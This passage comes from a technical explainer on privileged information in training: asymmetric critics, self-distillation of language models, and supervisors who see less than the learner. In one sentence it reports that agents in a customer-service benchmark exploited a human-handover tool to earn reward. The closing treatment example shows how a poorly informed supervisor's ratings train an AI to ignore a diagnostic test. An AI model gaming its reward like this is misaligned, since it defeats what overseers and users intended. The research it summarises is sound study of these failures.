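$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h, z) \,\big|\, h\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G \mid h, z] \,\big|\, h\bigr).$$

An ideal critic that receives $z$ removes the last term. In the example, before we added the actions, that term made up the entire variance of 25. If $z$ doesn't help predict the return, the term is zero and nothing improves. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a real critic also has to learn to use the information, and that too much of it might make the predictions worse.

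### A robot arm that learned from images

In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, a Fetch robot arm had to move a block. The policy received one camera image of the scene and another showing the goal. In the simulated version of the picking task, each image had 100 by 100 pixels with colour and depth, or 40,000 numbers. The critic received the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and the block, and the reward was 1 if the block was close to its target and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy and critic in simulation, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and then ran each policy five times on the real arm.

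| Training | Pick up the block | Push it forward | Move it to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with the state | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Critic with images only | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copying a teacher with the state, using DAgger | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copying the same teacher, using behaviour cloning | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In simulation, DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward. The researchers suggest that the teacher may have relied on information that wasn't in the images. However, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) notes that the camera had an almost complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. The state therefore gave the critic little information that wasn't already in the image, and mainly saved it from having to learn to extract that information.

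### Same state, different knowledge

The clear view also hid a flaw in the design. The critic received the state but no history. That was enough for the arm, whose policy reacted only to the current image, because the critic could predict the policy's next action from the state. But a policy with memory acts on past observations, which the state usually doesn't include.

The flaw matters because many algorithms *bootstrap*. They don't wait for the full return, but replace the rest of it with the critic's prediction at the next step:

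$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

This is less noisy than using the full return. But the next prediction depends on the action, so it no longer cancels out of the gradient, and any error in it can bias training.

Suppose that in the two-door game, where looking reduces the reward by 0.1, the player currently looks first and then opens the correct door in 10% of games, and opens a door at random in the other 90%. The state is the location of the prize, which looking doesn't change, so a critic that receives only the state has to give the same value before and after looking. Training settles on 0.54, the value at which $\delta_t$ averages zero over all steps. A critic that also receives the history gives 0.54 before looking and 1 after.

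| First action | Average signal, state only | Average signal, history and state |
|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.1 + 0.54 − 0.54 = −0.10 | −0.1 + 1 − 0.54 = 0.36 |
| Open a door at random | 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 | 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 |

A critic given only the state scores looking 0.06 lower than guessing, so the player learns to look less often. If the critic is also given the history, looking scores 0.40 higher than guessing, which is the true difference between earning 0.9 and 0.5. The state-only critic credits the benefit of looking one step too late. When the informed player opens the correct door, the signal is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and the credit goes to opening the door rather than to looking.

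This player's fate depends on where training starts. If it already looked in more than a quarter of games, the critic's value would be above 0.6, guessing would score below −0.1, and training would favour looking after all. A player that rarely looks will give it up. (If the algorithm used full returns instead of bootstrapping, the state-only critic would cancel out of the average gradient, as before.)

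Baisero and Amato prove that the problem is general. For a policy with memory, the value of a state usually isn't well defined, because it would have to average over histories of every length, which have no fixed distribution. In practice, the critic's target may keep shifting with the latest batch of training data. Even where the value is well defined, it is usually biased. Suppose an agent has looked all around a room by turning left four times, or by turning right four times. It has the same belief about the room either way, but its policy may act differently next and so earn different returns. A critic that receives only the state predicts the same average return after both histories.

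### Giving the critic both

Baisero and Amato's solution is a critic that receives the history and the state. The history determines what the policy will do, and the state determines how the environment will respond. If we average this critic's ideal predictions over the states that are compatible with a history, we get exactly the value of that history:

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\bigl[V^\pi(h, s)\bigr].$$

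The policy gradient therefore stays the same on average. The experiments tested three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. In the Heaven-Hell tasks, one exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1, and the agent has to visit a priest in a dead end to find out which is which. In the Shopping tasks, the agent has to find an item whose position it sees only if it asks.

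| Tasks | History only | State only | History and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell, two versions | Fails | Fails | Learns the task |
| Shopping, two versions | Learns | Learns slowly, ends up worse | Learns faster or ends up better |
| Car-Flag | Fails | Learns | Learns |
| Cleaner | Learns | Learns, then collapses | Learns |
| Memory-Four-Rooms, two versions | Learns | Fails | Learns |

At the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task, the state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs gave a higher value after a visit, so the agent could learn that the detour was worthwhile.

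Baisero and Amato doubt that the state helps by adding information. The policy gradient needs only the value of the history, and they argue that any state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one. They think the state is just a convenient summary that makes histories easier to evaluate. That is plausible when the history already contains the answer, as in the robot-arm images, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the return depends on the true state. In the example with returns of 10 and 0, a critic given a randomly drawn state would be wrong by 10 half the time. Its mean squared error would be 50, compared with 25 for a critic without any state and 0 for a critic given the true state.

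### What the theory guarantees

An unbiased critic could still learn slowly. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares bounds on the errors of critics with and without the state. The policy it studies acts on a fixed summary of the history, such as the last few observations. This can cause *aliasing*, where histories that lead to different beliefs have the same summary.

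The earlier robot, which slips more often on ice than on concrete, shows how this happens. Suppose its summary of the past contains only its latest step, on which it slipped. The probability of ice is 0.97 if it also slipped on the step before and 0.73 if it didn't. The summary is the same in both cases, and the probability of ice given only the summary is 0.86.

For a critic without the state, Lambrechts and colleagues bound the typical error by a sum of four terms:

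$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ comes from limited training and shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ after $K$ updates. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ arises because the critics are linear and may not represent the true values exactly. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ reflects the difference between the situations the critic trains on and the later ones it bootstraps from. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ adds up the differences over time between the true belief and the belief based on the summary, and more training doesn't reduce it. If the critic also receives the state, $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ is zero and the other terms keep the same form. A similar term for mistaken beliefs also disappears from the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one.

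But another term in the upper bound can grow. In the algorithm studied, each policy update fits a function of the summary and the action to the estimated advantages. If the advantages also vary with the hidden state, the fit may be worse, because the policy can't respond to a state it doesn't receive. The comparison is also between upper bounds, so it shows a likely source of the benefit but doesn't prove that a critic with the hidden state always learns faster.

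The plain algorithm can also need an enormous amount of data. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* considers problems where any two different beliefs lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, the number of episodes the plain algorithm needs on these problems grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. It needs so many because these problems require a great deal of computation and it does only a modest amount per episode, even though far fewer episodes would contain enough information.

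The paper's alternative does more computation per episode. It uses the simulator's state to learn an approximate belief $b(s \mid z)$ for every short history $z$, and then updates the policy for all of these histories together:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, Q(z, s, a)\Bigr).$$

Here $Q(z,s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the return after action $a$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. At the start of the two-door game, opening the left door is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its weighted value is 0.5. For a player that knows how to use what it sees, looking is worth 0.9 in both states. The update therefore immediately favours looking, while the plain algorithm has to play many games to average out the luck. With this method, the number of episodes grows only polynomially, and the computing time grows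 slightly faster than polynomially.

The experiments used small problems, with two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps. The belief-weighted method got more reward than the plain one on seven of the eight problems where the history determines the state (7.10 against 6.41 on one, for example), though many of the differences were small compared with the variation in the results. Copying a privileged teacher got the most reward on all eight, as expected when the student can work out the state. The belief-weighted method also beat the plain one on randomly generated problems where the history does not determine the state.

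These results all assume that the critic receives the exact, complete state. The theory is also incomplete beyond critics. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), there is still no detailed explanation of why privileged information helps to train world models, which are learned simulators of the environment.

### Choosing what to show the critic

During training, developers may have an extra camera or a few good sensors, but not the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic given the history can also receive any state-dependent signal without biasing the policy gradient. That signal can be the action a privileged teacher would take. The policy learns from reward and never copies the teacher's action, so this use of a teacher creates no imitation gap.

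A signal can be harmless on average and still be useless, so Ebi and colleagues propose two tests of usefulness. The first needs only episodes from some exploratory policy, which can act at random. It predicts the return and the signal from the history and action, subtracts these predictions from the actual values, and checks whether the remainders are related. It then shuffles the remainders between episodes to see how strong a relationship chance alone would produce. The second test trains one critic with the signal and one without it, then compares their errors on held-out episodes.

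They tried both on a synthetic problem with five state features. The policy observed features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. Each score below is the sum of test returns throughout training, so faster learning raises it. The p-values come from the test that compares critics and are averaged over ten runs. A low p-value is evidence that the signal improves predictions.

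| Features added for the critic | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106,000 | – |
| 3 | 108,000 | 0.397 |
| 4 | 108,000 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 110,000 | 0.232 |
| 3 and 4 | 107,000 | 0.009 |
| 4 and 5 | 123,000 | 0.003 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 119,000 | 0.072 |

The two features that determine the reward gave the highest score. Their lead over the full state means little, because scores typically varied by 16,000 or more between runs. Their lead over a critic with no extra features is more convincing, at roughly twice its standard error. With features 3 and 4, the critic's predictions clearly improved but the policy learned no faster, which is a reason for caution about the test itself.

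On twelve standard tasks, with 20 runs each, critics given chosen signals often did as well as or better than critics given the full state. In Concentration, the critic with the full state did poorly, probably because most of the state was irrelevant. But the full state was slightly better in Heaven-Hell, and in Repeat First the critic without privileged information did best. For six of the tasks, the researchers show only the best of the signals they tried, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

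### Critics that have the answer

With language models, the privileged information is often a reference answer. Qi and colleagues point out that the problem already determines its answer, so an ideal critic would make the same predictions without seeing the reference. A real critic benefits from the reference because it can judge whether a half-finished solution is on track without having to solve the problem itself.

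Venkatraman and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on reasoning puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku. They compared a privileged critic with an ordinary one and, where they sampled several responses per problem, with a method that has no critic. That method uses the average reward of the responses as its baseline and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The privileged critic led to the highest reward in all four settings. Its lead was largest on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn and the critic had the completed grid.

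On the programming task, the privileged critic received three other responses to the same problem and their rewards, rather than an answer key. This is allowed because the model wrote those responses independently of the one being scored. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average-reward baseline, and the privileged critic did better than both. With only two or three runs per setting, the smaller gains are uncertain. The algorithm used full returns without bootstrapping, so the privileged information could affect the policy only by reducing noise.

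Giving the critic the answers can help a model learn faster, but with a small training set it can also make the model overfit sooner. When Qi and colleagues did this while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems, the training reward rose faster. The model's score on AIME 2025, a maths contest that wasn't in the training set, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined.

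Their experiments also show how easily bootstrapping can let a critic's errors into training. The weight of the final reward is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ for each token between it and the token being scored. Training was stable with $\lambda = 1$ but unstable with $\lambda = 0.99$ until they made other changes, such as keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. Over 1,000 tokens, a factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of the final reward to about 0.00004, so the signal for the first token comes almost entirely from the critic. Qi and colleagues' final method adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response, which keeps that weight at about 0.08.

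Privileged information changes only how precisely the algorithm estimates the objective, not the objective itself, if the critic is just a baseline for full returns or if it bootstraps from accurate predictions based on both history and state. The best policy in the two-door game is still to look first, whatever information the critic receives. The reward alone defines success, so if it is faulty, a critic with perfect information will only help the policy learn the wrong behavior from fewer attempts.

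## What does a language model learn from a copy that has seen the answer?

A language model can use extra information as soon as someone adds it to the prompt, so one model can serve as both teacher and student. The student copy gets only a maths problem, while the teacher copy also gets a worked solution. *On-policy self-distillation* trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher produces. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning at about the same time as several similar methods appeared. This teacher can cause an imitation gap because it gives the student a target to copy, which a critic with the answer does not.

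### Scoring an answer token by token

Zhao and colleagues give the example of finding the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which arrives at 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer $\hat y$ of up to 1,024 tokens.
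2. The teacher reads this answer and writes nothing. At each position $n$, it gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the problem $x$, the reference solution $y^*$ and the student's text so far.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own and averages the mismatch over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\bigr).$$

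4. The algorithm adjusts the student to reduce this loss. The teacher keeps the model's original parameters.

Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that each token's score in the student moves in proportion to $p_T - p_S$, the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. If the teacher gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4, training makes "14" more likely, even if the student wrote "12". In SDPO, a closely related method, the extra information can be an error message. The student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher scores the program with the error message in its prompt.

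As in DAgger, the student visits the states and the teacher labels them. The loss contains no reward, so the student learns about correctness only through the teacher.

The usual alternative is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. For each problem, Zhao and colleagues used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for GRPO and one answer of up to 1,024 tokens for self-distillation. The difference in computing time is smaller than these token counts suggest. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds at an equal budget.

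### Best scores and final scores

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested them on three maths contests of 30 problems each. These are the average scores:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
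| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

Self-distillation beats GRPO at every size if we take the best checkpoint. But by the end of its 100 steps, the 4-billion model's gain has shrunk from 2.4 points to 0.2, and both larger models are below GRPO's best. GRPO's final scores might also be lower than its best, so the fairest comparison is between the two "best" columns, although choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates both methods' scores. Only the smallest model has a large gain on either measure. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) reports the same pattern in its own runs, with gains of 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 points from the smallest model to the largest.

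The method's cap on how much any one token can add to the loss may also matter. Zhao and colleagues added it because teacher and student differed more on connecting words and other stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, and it prevented a collapse in training. But Hossain and colleagues prove that the cap can reverse the training signal. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The first token's term in the loss is 0.53, far above the cap of 0.05, so raising that token's probability slightly no longer reduces the loss. Only the second token's term still affects the update, so training raises the student's probability for the token that the teacher gives only 0.1.

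### Training the teacher as well

Zhao and colleagues assume that the model can already use a solution well. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that models often have to learn this. Their method, π-Distill, trains the teacher and student together. They wanted to train smaller agents from the records of a stronger one. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning, so the records may show only actions, such as looking up a customer's order. The teacher sees either the record's function calls with their arguments, the function names alone, or a hint that the model being trained wrote after reading the record.

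The teacher and student share all their parameters and differ only in their prompts. The teacher attempts the task, and the algorithm maximizes $\alpha J_T + (1-\alpha)J_S$, where

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\bigl[R(o)\bigr] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S), \qquad J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\Bigl[\tfrac{\pi_S(o)}{\pi_T(o)}\,R(o)\Bigr] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

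Here $o$ is an attempt and $R(o)$ is its reward. The first objective, like the penalty that Messikommer and colleagues used for robots, trains the teacher to succeed in ways that the student might also have chosen. The second trains the student to earn more reward, and its fraction corrects for the attempts having come from the teacher. That correction can only reweight attempts the teacher made, so in the two-door game, a teacher that never looked would produce no attempts from which the student could learn that looking is worthwhile.

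Penaloza and colleagues trained agents to plan trips under constraints in TravelPlanner and to handle simulated customer service for a shop in the τ-Bench benchmark. The records came from a DeepSeek model whose reasoning is public, so the researchers could also test the standard approach of imitating the full reasoning and then using reinforcement learning. π-Distill consistently outperformed that approach, even though its teacher saw only actions. The agents also did well on airline customer service and on seven search-based question-answering tasks that weren't in their training.

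The researchers' own version of on-policy self-distillation, in which the student makes the attempts, beat the standard approach in some cases. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' version, it adds the task reward to the loss, so these results don't show that copying alone is enough to train agents. The researchers also removed a tool for handing customers over to a human because the models exploited it to earn reward.

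### Why the teacher discourages hesitation

Before they answer, many recent models write a long passage of "thinking" in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on their own thinking, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on the same three kinds of contest. The average score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 for the smallest Qwen3 model, a relative drop of 17%, and from 61.2 to 60.4 for OLMo-7B, the least affected.

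The training answers stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 38,912, so the models might have got used to short answers. To check this, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model to learn from a larger teacher model under the same limit. The smallest model's score rose to 39.2 when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0 when the teacher was also given the solution. The limit was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

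After self-distillation, the models did as well as before or better when the test allowed only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse when they had room for long reasoning, because they stopped sooner without having the solution that let the teacher stop early.

Writing "wait, let me check" is like looking behind the doors. It uses tokens, and it helps only a model that doesn't yet know whether it has made a mistake. The teacher can go straight to the right step, so it gives these words a low probability, and the student learns to leave them out. This loss is more avoidable than the one with the doors, because a maths problem determines its answer and the student could often work out the missing information by thinking for longer. But training discourages the student from doing so.

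Kaur and colleagues measured this effect on individual words. In one of the student's correct attempts, the teacher that had seen the solution gave the word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. After training with such a teacher, the smallest model wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. After training with the larger teacher that saw only the problem, the rate was 3.8.

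In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how having a solution changes the teacher's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it could sometimes solve, and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Added to the prompt | Score | Tokens per answer | Hesitation words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
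|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its thinking passage | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution's help | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of hesitation words falls by 95% from the first row to the last. Much of the drop comes from shorter answers, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also falls by two thirds.

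Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and its score on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 54.8 to 51.0. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, the score fell to 20.2. So training on correct answers can do great harm if their author had information the student won't have. Self-distillation with the full solution shown also lowered the model's score on this contest, by about 40%.

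Chemistry questions gave the opposite result, with shorter answers and higher scores. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the range of problems. A model that practises a few kinds of question can learn a direct way to solve each, but an unfamiliar contest problem may require several attempts.

None of this proves that losing the hesitation words causes the lower scores. The guided answers in the fine-tuning test were also about a sixth as long, so they probably left out useful working as well as doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of hesitation. It trained models on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. One reasoning model's AIME score fell from 50 to 30, equivalent to six problems on a 30-problem contest, and three other models also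 got worse.

A student can also learn the wrong thing by memorizing. Each training problem normally comes with one reference solution, so the student could match its teacher by remembering which answer belongs to which problem, and this is useless on new problems. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, call such shortcuts leakage, and reduce them by aiming for a compromise between teacher and student:

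$$p_{\text{target}} \;\propto\; p_T^{\,1-\alpha}\, p_S^{\,\alpha}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ increases with the disagreement between the teacher and the student. For example, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the student gives each 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target probabilities are about 0.91 and 0.09. The method outperformed SDPO and GRPO on science questions. But a large disagreement can also mean that the student has made a mistake, and the formula then weakens the teacher's correction.

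### Why the answers become more alike

A model can get better on average while losing its less common ways of solving problems. One way to detect this is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies teachers whose privileged information is another correct answer by the same student. Robert and Qader describe the paper's results for an 8-billion-parameter model as a rise in pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 and a fall in pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The paper compares self-distillation with GRPO, so these figures may show the difference between two trained models rather than a change from the untrained one.

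Suppose a model uses method A three times as often as method B, and both always give the right answer. A reward treats them equally, so ideal reinforcement learning that also keeps the model close to its starting point preserves the ratio of 3 to 1. In self-distillation, three quarters of the sampled demonstrations use method A, and a teacher that has just read one favours similar answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the best student for this objective:

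$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Bigl[\ln\tfrac{\pi_0(y \mid x, y')}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $y'$ is a randomly chosen correct demonstration, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If each demonstration triples the odds of its own method and $\beta$ is 0, the ratio rises from 3 to about 5.2. Repeating the process with demonstrations from the new model raises the ratio to about 11.

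The researchers tested this with a task where a model finds a path through a graph whose nodes are named after things like birds or fruits. Several routes reach the target, some short and some long, and each passes through a different category. The self-distilled models did well on average but used the fewest categories. When they removed a link from the routes to one of the two target nodes, so that fewer paths worked, the self-distilled models failed completely. Models trained with GRPO also had fairly low diversity until the researchers added a reward for using different categories, so some of the narrowing isn't specific to self-distillation.

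### How much does the solution add?

A better score after self-distillation doesn't prove that the student learned from the solution. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the student can think at test time, but it trains on short answers that it writes without thinking first, while the teacher scores those answers in thinking mode. The teacher therefore differs from the student during training both in having privileged information, the solution, and in using thinking mode.

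Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the two. They collected 5,319 maths problems and prepared six references for each, all with the same final answer: the answer alone, the central idea, a list of key steps, a polished solution, a summary and a full reasoning trace. The shortest averages 13 tokens and the longest 4,916. One control teacher saw only the problem, and another saw the answer to a different problem. These are the gains in percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B:

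| Added to the teacher's prompt | Similar problems, after 100 steps | Three contests, after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| A full reasoning trace | 2.38 | 2.29 |

On similar problems, the model achieved more than half of the best gain without any reference, and the wrong answer worked about as well as no reference. On the contests, the full trace did worse than no reference.

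The polished solution's advantage over no reference on similar problems was 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. This was not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. It would have been significant as a single test, but they compared six references, and six independent tests of useless references would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

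The results for the second model, SmolLM3-3B, are clearer evidence of a benefit. After 50 steps, students whose teacher had the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than students trained without a reference. By step 100, every version tested scored below the original model, though the full trace made the drop smaller. The benefit also depended on whether the students could think before answering. When they had to answer without thinking, the full-trace students scored 10.6 points lower at step 50 than those trained without a reference.

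The content of a long reference seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution or the key steps with those from an unrelated problem, scores fell by about two points. Both drops remained statistically significant after correction, although each comes from a single training run.

The gains without a reference probably come from the difference in modes. They were largest on problems Qwen had failed in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when allowed to think. The teacher's thinking-mode scores seem to make the model more reliable at something it could already do. Hossain and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. In the smallest model, the thinking mode accounted for 55% of the mismatch between teacher and student, the text around the reference for 15%, and the reference itself for only 30%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the reference's share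 was 17%.

Zhang and colleagues also helped explain why Zhao and colleagues reported gains but Kaur and colleagues found harm. When Zhang's team had the students write long thinking answers during training, but kept the teacher and references the same, the gains became losses in both model families.

They were less able to confirm that lost hesitation is the reason. The teacher penalized hesitation words both in the runs that helped and in the runs that harmed. Removing those words from the loss barely changed how often the student used them and didn't improve its score. But they tried this only with short direct answers, where training was already helping, so the result doesn't rule out Kaur and colleagues' explanation for long answers.

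### A perfect teacher can teach nothing

A teacher's success rate is a poor measure of how well it can teach, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. The task is to write a string of $T$ identical bits. The teacher always succeeds by repeating the last bit of the student's attempt, but the student learns nothing because it can't predict that bit. The student succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, so a longer string widens the gap between their success rates without making the teacher more useful.

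The teacher becomes useful if it always writes the student's first bit instead. It is still perfect, but now the student can also see that bit from the second position on. The averaged teacher therefore repeats the bit with certainty, and a student that copies this teacher always succeeds.

Feng and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of transfer. Let $\bar q$ be the averaged teacher, and let $Q(a)$ be the chance that the current student $p$ ends up succeeding if its next token is $a$. The teacher's advice is useful at that point if

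$$\sum_a \bigl(\bar q(a) - p(a)\bigr)\,Q(a) > 0,$$

which means that the averaged teacher favours tokens from which the student itself could go on to succeed. A brilliant step that only the teacher could follow up doesn't count.

Their method, PAST, is meant to train such a teacher. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt as well as the reference solution. If the attempt was correct, the teacher learns to reproduce the student's probabilities. If it was wrong, the teacher learns by reinforcement to reach the right answer, with a penalty for moving far from the student. The student then learns to copy this teacher on the student's original attempts. The experiment tested the method's two parts separately on Qwen3-1.7B, with three runs each. The scores are averages over three contests, and the original model scored 38.6.

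| | Teacher not trained | Teacher trained |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher doesn't see the attempt | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Teacher sees the attempt | 43.4 | 48.4 |

Together, the two ingredients add 5.6 points to ordinary self-distillation (95% interval 2.6 to 8.3), but neither adds much alone. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a single run raised the average by only 0.8 points and lowered the score on one contest. Ordinary self-distillation gained 4.2 points when Feng and colleagues trained in thinking mode, but Kaur and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found losses for the same model in that mode. Until this discrepancy is explained, the size of PAST's advantage remains uncertain.

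### What should the teacher see?

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it at test time. They consider the final answer riskiest, followed by full solutions, with plans and feedback on errors safer. The rule fits the robots that could infer friction from their own movement. The ranking is less certain, as they acknowledge. Kaur and colleagues found that the full solution did more harm than the answer alone. Robert and Qader also cite an experiment in which step-by-step hints led to a score of 71.3 on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.0 for no extra information and 59.5 for the final answer. However, the teacher in that experiment was a stronger model rather than a copy of the student.

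The best results so far come from information about the student's own attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate, frozen model write a step-by-step critique of the attempt, then added it to the teacher's prompt. Students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than those trained with GRPO. The critique keeps the student's correct steps and rewrites the wrong ones, so the teacher's probabilities change mainly where the reasoning fails. A reference solution may take a different route from the start, and the teacher then pulls the student away from correct steps.

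*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) adds another reason. A teacher that only assigns probabilities cannot work through the student's attempt to find the mistake. In the paper's method, the model first writes a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains the error, and the teacher then scores the attempt given the critique. To check that the critique's content causes the change in scores, the paper proposes comparing it with a critique of an answer to another problem.

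Agents need similar help because an error message may appear long after the decision that caused it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) points out that a message about the current step may not explain the failure, while a complete successful demonstration reveals future actions the student couldn't know about. The paper instead has a model read the whole attempt and write a short diagnosis of each step. The teacher sees only the diagnosis for the step it is scoring.

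Hossain and colleagues instead changed which attempts the teacher scores. They cut off student answers partway and had both copies, one with the solution and one without, continue from there. When the original attempt had ended wrongly, the smallest model reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. So the teacher's advantage is greatest where the student is least able to follow it, and about 70% of ordinary training falls on attempts that never reach a correct answer.

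Their method samples eight answers per problem, keeps the shortest correct one for training, and usually shows the teacher one of the student's unsuccessful attempts instead of a solution. It gained 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, including the largest, where ordinary self-distillation gained almost nothing. However, it requires more sampling and doesn't help the student with problems it never solves. It also needs a correct final answer for each problem, because with a faulty answer key it would select the wrong attempts and the teacher would reinforce them.

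## What goes wrong when the supervisor sees less than the learner?

The methods described so far give extra information to a teacher or critic, and they all rely on a correct reward or answer key. When the supervisor has less information than the learner, the reward can be wrong.

Suppose an AI system chooses treatments for patients, of whom 60% have disease A and 40% have disease B. Each disease has a treatment that always cures it and does nothing for the other. The AI sees a test result that shows which disease each patient has, but its supervisor doesn't.

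Suppose first that the supervisor rates each treatment by how likely it seems to work. Without seeing the test result, the supervisor rates treatment A 0.6 and treatment B 0.4 for every patient. The AI learns to give everyone treatment A, which cures 60% of them. Following the test would cure everyone, but it would lower the AI's average rating from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so training teaches the AI to ignore the test.

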